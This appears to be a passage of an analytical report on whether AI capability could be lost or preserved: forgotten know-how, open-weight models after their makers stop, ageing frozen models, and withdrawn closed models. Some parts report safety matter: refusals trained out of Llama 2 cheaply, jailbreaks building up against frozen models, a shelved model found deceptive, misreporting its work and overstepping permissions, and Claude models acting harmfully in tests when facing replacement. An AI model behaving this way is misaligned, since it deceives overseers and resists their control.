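Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank from 1975 to 1989, then shut down the production facility. Around 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, was preparing to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

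In March 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. NNSA spent about $69 million on solving the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead, planned for September 2007, was delayed by a year.

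Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. NNSA had foreseen the risk and made a plan that included building a new production facility early and practising in a small existing one, but it did not carry out the plan properly. Better management might have avoided much of the delay, even with the same gaps in the records.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the W76, published its own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, in 2009. Engineers reconstructed the old process from the surviving records and followed it, but the product's quality was unreliable. They eventually found that the process had depended on a feature of one raw material that the original workers did not know mattered, and that the modern supply of that material was slightly different.

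The two accounts describe different kinds of loss. In the GAO's account, people failed to pass on what they knew, and better record-keeping would have prevented the loss. Los Alamos found something that nobody had known, so no record could have contained it. The process worked in the 1980s because the plant kept buying the same ingredients and doing the same things.

NNSA also had little freedom to accept a different material. It considered a substitute, but the United States had stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, so it could not confirm in the usual way that a changed warhead would work. Nobody reproducing GPT-2 faced such a restriction. Karpathy could use different text, chips and methods of updating the weights, and his model only had to match GPT-2's score. This difference in what counted as success probably explains as much of the contrast between the cases as the difference between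 software and chemistry does.

NNSA was making Fogbank again by 2008, and according to Los Alamos the engineers now understand the process better than the people who invented it. The loss caused a delay of about a year and cost the government tens of millions of dollars, which it could afford. A sponsor with less money, or less need of the material, might have given up.

### Whether nuclear weapons can be "uninvented"

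In 1995, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, challenged the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, which resembles Stout's claim that AI will not go back in the box. Their paper was *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers at the American laboratories, who said that the physics and the computer programs left a great deal to judgement. New designers learned that judgement over years, by working beside experienced ones and comparing predictions with test results.

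MacKenzie and Spinardi also argued from history that if information were the hard part of making a bomb, later countries should have built one much faster than the first. The Manhattan Project took about three years, from 1942 to 1945. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, almost six years later, although several of its leading scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. They concluded that if all design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A country could still make them, but it would have to redo much of the original work.

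One reply is that Britain was slower because it was poorer and spent far less than the Americans had. Much of the time also went on building factories. An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that outsiders can do the design work. The Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. MacKenzie and Spinardi's defenders can answer that the physicists never had to build the bomb, and that unwritten skill matters most in building.

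In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling expected that after disarmament a dozen or so countries would keep plans for rebuilding their arsenals quickly in a crisis. If he was right, governments would deliberately preserve the skill that must be lost for nuclear weapons to be uninvented.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that a second invention would be easier than the first, if only because people would know that it could succeed. Daniel Selsam, another researcher in OpenAI's GPT-4.5 conversation, made a similar point about AI, calling knowing that something is possible "a huge cheat code". In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, without publishing its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method.

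The uninvention argument is therefore strongest where everybody stops for a long time and the product must meet an exact specification. A funding crash would probably stop only some AI developers, and for less than a generation. An enforced worldwide ban lasting decades would come closer to the case MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind.

### The knowledge behind a frontier model

Much of the knowledge needed to train a large model is public. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, have described their designs and training methods at length. Closed developers disclose much less. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, amount of computation, training data and training method. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat OpenAI's training run, though they can reach the same ability by another method, as DeepSeek did.

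Other knowledge exists mainly as code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a series of small improvements to the training of the smallest GPT-2. Many saved only a second or less, and most had no paper of their own. This knowledge was public but still depended on somebody maintaining it. After the owner of the code repository became inactive, readers had to look for updates among submitted changes that nobody had merged.

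Code does have a great advantage over Fogbank's paper records. METR reports that in the same contest, an AI agent discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a mistake people had overlooked for months. Anyone who copied and ran the program would have reproduced the mistake, along with everything else nobody had noticed, while someone who rebuilt it from a written description would have got a different result without knowing why. A laboratory that archived its code, data and logs would preserve many things its own staff did not understand.

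Archived code can still stop working. According to RepoPilot, changes to hardware or other software can break some of nanochat's specially written chip instructions. If a company with a private archive failed, a buyer might take over its code and logs, or nobody might pay to store them.

### What the staff know

Records from large training runs suggest that they still take a lot of work by experienced people after the code is ready. In 2022 Meta published OPT-175B, an attempt to match OpenAI's GPT-3, along with the team's logbook of more than a hundred pages. The team trained the model on 992 chips over about two months. Machines kept failing, and the model's error sometimes shot up instead of falling. Staff restarted the run by hand at least 35 times, often from an earlier checkpoint with changed settings. The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on average but did worse on some tasks.

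Google had similar trouble with PaLM in the same year. The error jumped on about 20 occasions during the training of the largest version. Engineers could not fully explain the jumps, but they got past each one by going back to a checkpoint from shortly before it and skipping a few hundred batches of data. The same data did not cause a jump when they tried it from a different checkpoint, so the data alone was not the cause.

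While training GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers were investigating several seemingly unrelated faults. Nearly all of them came from one rare bug in a basic function for adding numbers in PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use. The team had voted on the most likely cause, and this bug had received the fewest votes.

Staff can write down such remedies once they have found them, as Meta did in its public logbook. The skill also seems to be spreading. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 without any unrecoverable jump in the error and without going back to an earlier checkpoint. However, developers report their failures selectively, and a laboratory that abandoned a run has little reason to publish the log, so the known cases are mostly runs that somebody rescued.

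There is less evidence about what happens when a team breaks up. In early 2024, Stability AI lost several of the researchers who had invented its image generator, Stable Diffusion. That June it released the next version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and users mocked the distorted human bodies it produced. The departed researchers founded Black Forest Labs, which in August released FLUX.1, a model that many users preferred. Stability still had its code and data, but for a time the researchers who had left did better work.

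Stability was also short of money, so its weak release may have had causes other than the researchers' departure. If the skill did leave with them, they were using it again within months because investors funded a new company. In a general funding collapse, fewer such companies would be hiring. Some researchers would move to the surviving firms, and others would take up different work. An idle year or two would probably do limited harm to their skill, but a longer gap could do more. Y-12 had stopped making Fogbank more than ten years before NNSA needed it again.

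### Chips as the harder thing to remake

Retraining a model like GPT-2 hardly depends on the chip industry. According to the nanochat documentation, the program takes eight times as long on a single chip, so the March record corresponds to about 13 hours on one H100. A few working machines at a university would be enough. Chips are the main constraint on retraining a frontier model. If Fithian is right that GPT-6 Astra needed more than 100,000 of them for months, a small group could not train it again even if the code had been archived.

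Chip factories have problems much like Fogbank's. Intel's long-standing "Copy Exactly" policy is to reproduce an existing factory's equipment and settings in a new one, including details that seem irrelevant, because engineers cannot be sure which details affect the chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, postponed the start of production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025. It blamed a shortage of workers with the right experience and brought in technicians from Taiwan. The delay happened even though TSMC was repeating its own process, still employed its experts and had billions of dollars to spend.

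A collapse in AI funding would probably not close the most advanced chip factories altogether, since phones and ordinary computers also need their chips. The lines that make high-bandwidth memory and join it to AI processors are more exposed because they have few other large customers. If their owners shut them for several years and the workers moved on, restarting them could take much longer than retraining a model from saved code.

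## An open-weight model after its maker stops

Nobody has to retrain a model while a working copy of its weights exists. On 29 October 2026 the French company Mistral publicly released the roughly 1 trillion weights of its flagship model, Mistral Large 4. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company put the files on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, after three weeks of extra training in coding and cyber defence. If Mistral had gone out of business the next day, anyone who wanted to keep using the model would have needed the files, permission, software, chips and electricity.

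### Files that nobody can recall

The model's files are the easiest part to preserve. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that they take up about 610 GB when compressed to 4 bits per weight. They fit on a one-terabyte drive and can be downloaded in about 14 hours over a 100-megabit connection. Microsoft, the first cloud company to offer the model, would also have a copy.

Developers can't take back weights that other people have downloaded. Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and soon took it down because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded it put it online again. That August the company Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the usual source of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and users put that model back online too. But both models were popular, and an obscure model that few people had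 downloaded could disappear for good.

Dangerous abilities persist in the same way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists a report in *Open-weight models* which found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. It could do this before users had received the fixes. Z.ai could publish a safer version, but it could not make anyone using the original switch.

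Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. Anyone with the weights can try to train this behaviour away. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Moonshot instead left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the released model solved 81 per cent of the problems on Moonshot's own test, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. Leaving out the data probably has a more lasting effect than training a model to refuse, but it removed little of Kimi's cybersecurity ability.

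### Permission from a company that no longer exists

Mistral's licence lets people use the weights, change them and build them into products. Lautier notes that anyone who sells access to the model as a service must first reach an agreement with Mistral. If Mistral had closed, a new hosting company would have had to negotiate with whoever bought its rights. Most people could not run a model this large themselves, so the condition restricts their most likely way of using it, which is through such a host.

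A buyer of the rights would probably want to sell permission, but a competitor that bought them might prefer to refuse. Moonshot's licence is less restrictive, because a host needs a special agreement only if it earns more than $20 million a year. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the standard MIT licence, which has no such condition. So even when a model's files are available, a replacement service may not be able to start legally the day after the maker fails.

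### Fitting a trillion weights into memory

A chip can calculate quickly only with numbers in its own memory. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, a model with 1 to 1.05 trillion weights takes up 1,000 to 1,050 GB. A server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves 78 to 128 GB for the intermediate results the model keeps for every token of every conversation. The server could therefore handle only a limited number of long documents at once.

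Halving the precision to 4 bits should halve the size to between 500 and 525 GB. The actual file is 610 GB, probably because some weights stay at higher precision and the compressed format also stores scaling factors. Mistral recommends four B200 or B300 chips for this version. Four B200s have about 720 GB of memory, which leaves roughly 110 GB for conversations.

Unsloth, a company that compresses models, has made versions at about 2 bits per weight that take up 302 to 378 GB, and a 1-bit version that takes up 233 GB. The 2-bit versions would fit in the most expensive desktop Macs, which have 512 GB of memory. But Lautier found no public measurements of how much ability the model loses when compressed this much, so a small company can't rely on these versions as a replacement.

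Large 4 needs much less computation than its size suggests because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The chips must hold all of its trillion weights but calculate with only about 52 billion at a time.

### What an answer costs

Rental prices vary considerably between suppliers. At assumed round prices of $3.50 an hour for an H200 and $5 for a B200, the 8-bit version costs $28 an hour on eight H200s, and the 4-bit version costs $20 an hour on four B200s, or about $175,000 for a year of continuous use. For comparison, Karpathy's nanochat runs used H100s at $3 an hour.

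The cost of generating a token depends mainly on how many users share the machine. The chips read much the same weights from memory whether they serve one user or several, so extra users add little to the total cost until the memory is full or the processors are fully used.

| Users being served at once, at 40 tokens a second each | Tokens an hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144,000 | $139 |
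| 10 | 1.44 million | $14 |
| 66 | 9.5 million | $2.10 |

The last figure equals the price in Mistral's documentation for a million output tokens. Mistral also charges $0.70 per million input tokens, but the table leaves out both that charge and the work of processing the input.

A four-chip server can probably serve 66 users at once. NVIDIA claims that its 72-chip GB200 systems can produce more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt with the older Mistral Large 3, at 40 tokens a second for each user. That is around 6,700 tokens a second per chip, assuming about 1.7 kilowatts per chip and allowing for Large 4's greater computation per token. Chips in a small server would be slower than those in a large system, but they need only a tenth of that speed to serve 66 users. The wide margin matters because the claim comes from the company that sells the chips.

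Electricity is a small part of the cost of running the model. NVIDIA's figure implies about 0.06 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, which costs less than a cent at ordinary industrial prices. A system ten times less efficient would use only about six cents' worth. Doctorow's suggestion that giant models might all go offline after a crash therefore looks too pessimistic for a model like this one, as long as enough working chips remain. A host could charge what Mistral charges and cover its rent, but a firm with a few employees would find the model very expensive to run alone.

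### Software that has to match the chips

A separate program has to load the model's weights, group users' requests and send back the tokens. One of the most popular is vLLM, which is free. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.07* describes a package that combines one version of vLLM with specific versions of several other libraries and CUDA, the software that lets programs use NVIDIA's chips. One change in the release prevented crashes and incorrect output with certain compressed models on the chip generation that includes the B200. On some servers, operators still had to select a calculation method by hand.

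An operator can save the whole package and keep running it on the same machines until the chips fail and their replacements need newer software. Someone then has to adapt the program to the new chips and check that the model still gives correct answers.

Such adaptation can be quick when a company has a reason to do it. Huawei's engineers had Kimi K3.1 Pro running on the company's Ascend chips the day Moonshot released the weights, according to *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. They had started preparing before the release and reused their work on the previous Kimi model. But Huawei wanted to sell chips, and companies might not put the same effort into a five-year-old model with a few thousand users.

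The serving program also needs security fixes. In 2025 vLLM's developers repaired a flaw that could let an attacker run code on some servers over the network. Someone who kept an older version for stability would still have the flaw. Disconnecting the server from the internet reduces the risk but prevents the model from looking things up online.

### What would remain without closed models

If every closed model disappeared, users would have to rely on models whose weights were already published. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored closed and open-weight models on 27 October with version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The best open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, each scored 32, below Anthropic's small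 Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in the same tests, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Moonshot released them at the beginning of November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). One company's decision cut the gap from 26 points to 12. In mid-November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* put the new Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, which would widen the gap to 19 points if the score came from the same version of the index.

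Not everyone could afford the hardware to run the best fallback, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,400 GB even at 4 bits each. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB of memory, which would leave almost none for conversations, so an operator would need at least eight of the larger B300s. Large 4 needs half as many chips, but Lautier ranks it only fifth among open models on the general index. If that ranking also used version 5 of the index, Large 4 scored no more than 32.

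Some users would lose less than the full 12 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its maximum reasoning setting, which costs about $10 a task, and 35 at its lowest, which costs about $1. A business that could afford only the lowest setting might do better with Kimi, which scores 46, depending on what Kimi's own reasoning cost.

### How far behind in months

People often express the same gap as a delay, measured by how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's score. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that the lag since January had averaged four months on an index that combines many tests. An Epoch estimate from October 2025 was about three months.

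Edwards and Emberson put the gap between open and closed models at four months, or 8 points. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month lag is shorter because it counts only the time since some closed model passed the open model's score, and the best closed models have often moved well beyond that score since. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model, had reached 153.5 five months earlier, but by the end of April the best closed score was 159.4. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so no single comparison is very precise.

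yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives the same warning about a count made in June. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time was 9 points ahead of it.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who writes about language models, made a more recent count using a single Artificial Analysis index that is meant to stay comparable over time. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, most major open models were two to six months behind at release. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in early November. No open model had beaten it by 3 December, so its lag had grown to 93 days. That is about a month less than Edwards and Emberson's average, but the two figures use different indexes and this one is for a single model, so comparing them doesn't show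 whether the overall delay grew or shrank during the year.

Measuring open models' lag behind closed models on release day understates how far behind they are the rest of the time. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released. If Moonshot, Mistral and the other open-model developers all stopped while the closed laboratories continued, the lag would reach a year within about a year, even though nobody would have lost any capability they already had.

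### Why the gap in use may be larger

Developers can train on tasks like those in public tests, sometimes without meaning to. Private tests make this harder. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 of its index to version 5, it raised the share of private questions and answers to 60 per cent, and the open models' gap grew from 3 points to 12. The estimated loss quadrupled even though no model had become worse. The new version also covers different subjects, so private questions may not account for the whole change.

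Kimi K3.1 Pro's results vary widely. It had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on tasks done with typed computer commands. But it scored 37 per cent on a set of difficult academic questions, compared with 68 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34 per cent on scientific research tasks, compared with 63 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's researchers also found that open models were further behind in particular fields. The gap was six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

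Evidence from real users supports this. Agent Arena ranks models on how well they carry out long tasks, using signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands from people's own sessions. After more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but 13th overall, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. On Moonshot's own run of Terminal-Bench, it had scored less than a point below Claude Opus 5.5.

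Developers' comparisons also need care. Mistral's announcement shows Large 4 ahead of every other open model on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, with 19.7 per cent against 19.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis, using its own harness, measured a newer version of the DeepSeek model at 28 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 at 46. A programmer who had to switch from Opus to Large 4 would probably notice a bigger difference than "a few months" suggests.

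### How a frozen model ages

If Mistral closed, Large 4 would work exactly as before a year later, but people would be asking it about more recent events. In 2021, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind found that language models predicted new text less accurately the longer after their training period it was written. Using larger models did not solve the problem, but continued training on recent text reduced it.

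The effect on factual questions can be much larger. In 2023 Tu Vu and colleagues gave GPT-4 600 questions, many with answers that change over time. Under strict marking, it answered fewer than a third correctly, but with search results in the prompt it got about three-quarters right. Some questions contained false assumptions, which can mislead an up-to-date model too, so age did not cause all the errors.

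A frozen model's knowledge of programming also goes out of date, because libraries drop old functions and introduce new ones. In 2024, Chong Wang and colleagues tested seven models on code that used eight popular Python libraries. All seven sometimes chose functions that the libraries' developers had told people to stop using, far more often when the surrounding code was itself old. A company that used a frozen model to maintain old programs would therefore probably run into this problem often.

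An unchanged model's advice may also become unsafe as it goes out of date. In December 2021, security researchers revealed a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library. A model with training data up to September 2021 could still recommend the flawed versions without any warning.

Attacks on the model itself also accumulate. People can search on their own machines, for as long as they like, for prompts that defeat a frozen model, and a prompt that works will keep working. Mistral can respond to such discoveries while it exists, but afterwards each operator would have to add filters or retrain its own copy.

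Websites change their layout too, which affects models that book tickets or fill in forms. WebArena, a test of such work, uses its own copies of several types of website so that the pages stay the same. Users of a frozen model can't stop the real sites from changing. General models can often find a button that has moved, so this kind of ageing may be less severe than it was for XCON's rules.

These measurements concern separate kinds of task, and they do not add up to a yearly rate of decline for a whole model.

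### What repairs cost

The cheapest way to supply missing facts is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. At Mistral's prices, 5,000 tokens of documents cost about a third of a cent per question. Large 4 can take in about a million tokens in one prompt, so a user could include a library's whole manual. A manual of 200,000 tokens would cost 14 cents the first time, and 1.4 cents when the server could reuse its earlier work.

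Retrieval also works better than fine-tuning for new facts. Oded Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in 2023 on Mistral 7B, a much smaller predecessor of Large 4. On multiple-choice questions about events after its training, the model got about 48 per cent right on its own and 88 per cent when given relevant documents. Fine-tuning on the same documents raised the score to only about 50 per cent, or 59 per cent when the training text repeated each fact in several wordings.

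Fine-tuning makes more sense for habits, such as a preference for old functions, and the computation is cheap. Training Large 4 on 100 million tokens would take about 3 × 10^19 operations (six per weight per token, with 52 billion weights), somewhat fewer than the $73 nanochat run used. Even at a tenth of that run's efficiency, it would cost several hundred dollars.

Memory is the greater difficulty. Ordinary training needs around 16 bytes per weight, or 16,000 GB for a trillion weights, which would take about ninety B200 chips. Most people would instead keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones, as Lermen's team did to remove a model's refusals. This needs far fewer chips, but someone must still choose good examples and check that the model has not become worse at other tasks.

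Wang's team found an even simpler repair. When a model wrote an outdated function, their software replaced it with the current one and let the model continue. This corrected most cases, but somebody had to maintain the list of replacements. Thousands of users could share that work for a popular open model, while each user of an obscure one might have to do it alone.

### Who would raise the floor

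Open models also depend on rich sponsors. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips, and free downloads of the weights do not fund the next version. In a general funding collapse, several laboratories could stop releasing open models at the same time. Users would keep the models already published, but the best score among open models would stop rising or rise much more slowly.

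Alibaba, Amazon and Baidu have other businesses that could keep paying for AI, as computer sales paid for XCON, but they may not release the weights of their best models. Epoch's data lists many Qwen models with open weights, yet Alibaba offered the more powerful Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as services. A company under financial pressure might publish less, or it might publish more to attract customers to its cloud.

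Other people could also improve the weights Mistral left behind. Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28 to 41 per cent in the three weeks between its preview and its release. If training during those weeks had occupied all 3,800 chips, it would have used about 1.9 million chip-hours, or roughly $10 million at $5 an hour. Moonshot similarly made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. A government or a group of companies could afford work on this scale without paying to train a new model from scratch.

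However, besides money and the weights, they would need a large supply of practice tasks with reliable scoring for this kind of training, and developers seldom publish theirs. The first improvements may also be the easiest. Mistral wrote in October that it saw no sign of the gains slowing down, but three weeks is a short time to judge by.

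## Closed models that their makers withdrew

Users of a closed model can lose access to it overnight even though its weights remain intact on the maker's computers, whereas people who have downloaded Mistral Large 4 can keep using it whatever Mistral does. Users of GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 lost access this way in 2026, and a third model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was never released to the public. Lack of money was not the stated reason in any of these cases.

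### GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed ChatGPT's previous standard model, GPT-4o, from the menu. Willison noted at the time that developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model. So many paying customers complained that OpenAI changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for subscribers.

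The second removal lasted. In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could still use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. OpenAI explained that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

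That percentage probably understates demand, because free users could not choose the model. Press reports in 2025 suggested that about one ChatGPT user in twenty paid. If that was still true and OpenAI's percentage included free users, around 2 per cent of those who could select GPT-4o did so on a given day.

Lawsuits may also have contributed to GPT-4o's retirement. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The summary gives the lawsuits as a reason for the retirement, but OpenAI's notice does not mention them.

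GPT-5.2, the main replacement, was better at mathematics and programming, but that was little use to people who missed GPT-4o's manner. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes a people-pleasing style to which some users had become attached. #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) presents 645 survey responses and more than 1,300 testimonies, and asks OpenAI to restore the model or sell access to it as an extra. Responses collected by a campaign can't show how common these experiences were, but they are good evidence that the replacement did not meet some users' needs. OpenAI would also have found it hard to satisfy these users fully, because the style they missed was close to the behaviour blamed in the lawsuits.

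GPT-4o remained in the API, though not quite in the form that ChatGPT users knew. Developers had been able to call the current ChatGPT version as chatgpt-4o-latest. According to a user's post, *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, that version was also due to end in mid-February. That left developers with fixed versions from 2024.

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, including every fine-tuned version, on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026, although it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the shutdown. From 6 January, customers will also be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs through OpenAI's self-service system. A company that had fine-tuned GPT-4o to sort insurance claims, for example,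 would keep its training examples but lose the model. To get the same results, it would have to prompt a newer model or fine-tune an open-weight one.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to switch it off three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order received that day barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security organisations. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

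The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a reported way around Fable's safeguards. The company argued that weaker models already on sale could do the same things and that the finding did not justify a recall. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it also said that government researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

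The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Customers had been without the model for a little over 18 days, which McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) rounds up to 19.

Users lost Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, and had to fall back on its older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. For most people this was a small loss because Fable had been out for only three days, and they could go back to whatever they had used the week before. A year later, the same order would have disrupted companies that had built products around the model and perhaps forgotten how to manage without it.

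Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Fable through their clouds, but the order applied to the model, so they and their customers lost it too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. A business outside the United States could also conclude that its access to an American closed model depends on the American government as well as on the seller.

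Fable was also slightly less useful when it came back, because Anthropic had added a filter that more often stopped harmless requests during ordinary coding and passed them to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and then had to pay for it with usage credits.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

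People outside OpenAI missed an improvement but kept the model they had been using, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Jain said the new model had overcome its predecessor's "laziness". OpenAI intended to keep the underlying model and train it further, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Users waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned for the release. It is hard to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better at everything than GPT-6.1 Astra, because outsiders never had the earlier model to compare it with.

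The episode shows why a chart of public models can mislead. If GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than any earlier model, the frontier advanced in September even though the best model people could use stayed the same.

### Who keeps the weights

A maker that withdraws a model usually also decides whether to keep it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it used heavily in-house from then on. It admitted that retiring models has drawbacks for people who value them, and that it raises a safety problem because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests when they faced replacement.

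Storing a withdrawn model costs far less than running it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2,000 GB, which would cost roughly $500 a year in ordinary cloud storage at about two cents per gigabyte a month. Running even a compressed model of that size on rented chips would cost about $175,000 a year, as with Mistral Large 4. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. Each model needs its own space in the chips' memory, and an old one has few users to spread the cost over.

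The promise therefore covers keeping the files but not providing access to them, a distinction Zvi Mowshowitz also draws in his blog post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says only that the company hopes to make past models public again "at some point". Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has kept it available to paying subscribers, so a retired model can remain accessible if a company is willing to pay for it. However, outsiders cannot check that the other models' files exist, and the commitment lasts only for "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

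When Anthropic made this commitment, Mowshowitz had seen no other laboratory go as far. But xAI had already protected a model better by publishing the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, in August 2025. Copies now exist that do not depend on xAI. OpenAI's retirement notices for GPT-4o give dates and replacements but not what will happen to the weights, which a developer asked about on the company's forum in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*. OpenAI probably has a legal reason to keep the weights for now, because companies generally have to preserve evidence relevant to lawsuits against them.

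The law can also require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. A court or regulator could in principle order the deletion of a language model even if its maker was financially sound.

### What bankruptcy could do to the files

If Anthropic failed and ceased to exist, its promise would lapse when it was most needed. American law offers two main routes for a bankrupt firm. In a Chapter 11 reorganisation, the firm keeps operating while it renegotiates its debts, as several airlines have done, and users might notice no change. But someone has to lend it money in the meantime, and the lender would probably be reluctant to fund services that lose money. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a court-supervised trustee sells the company's assets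 and pays its creditors.

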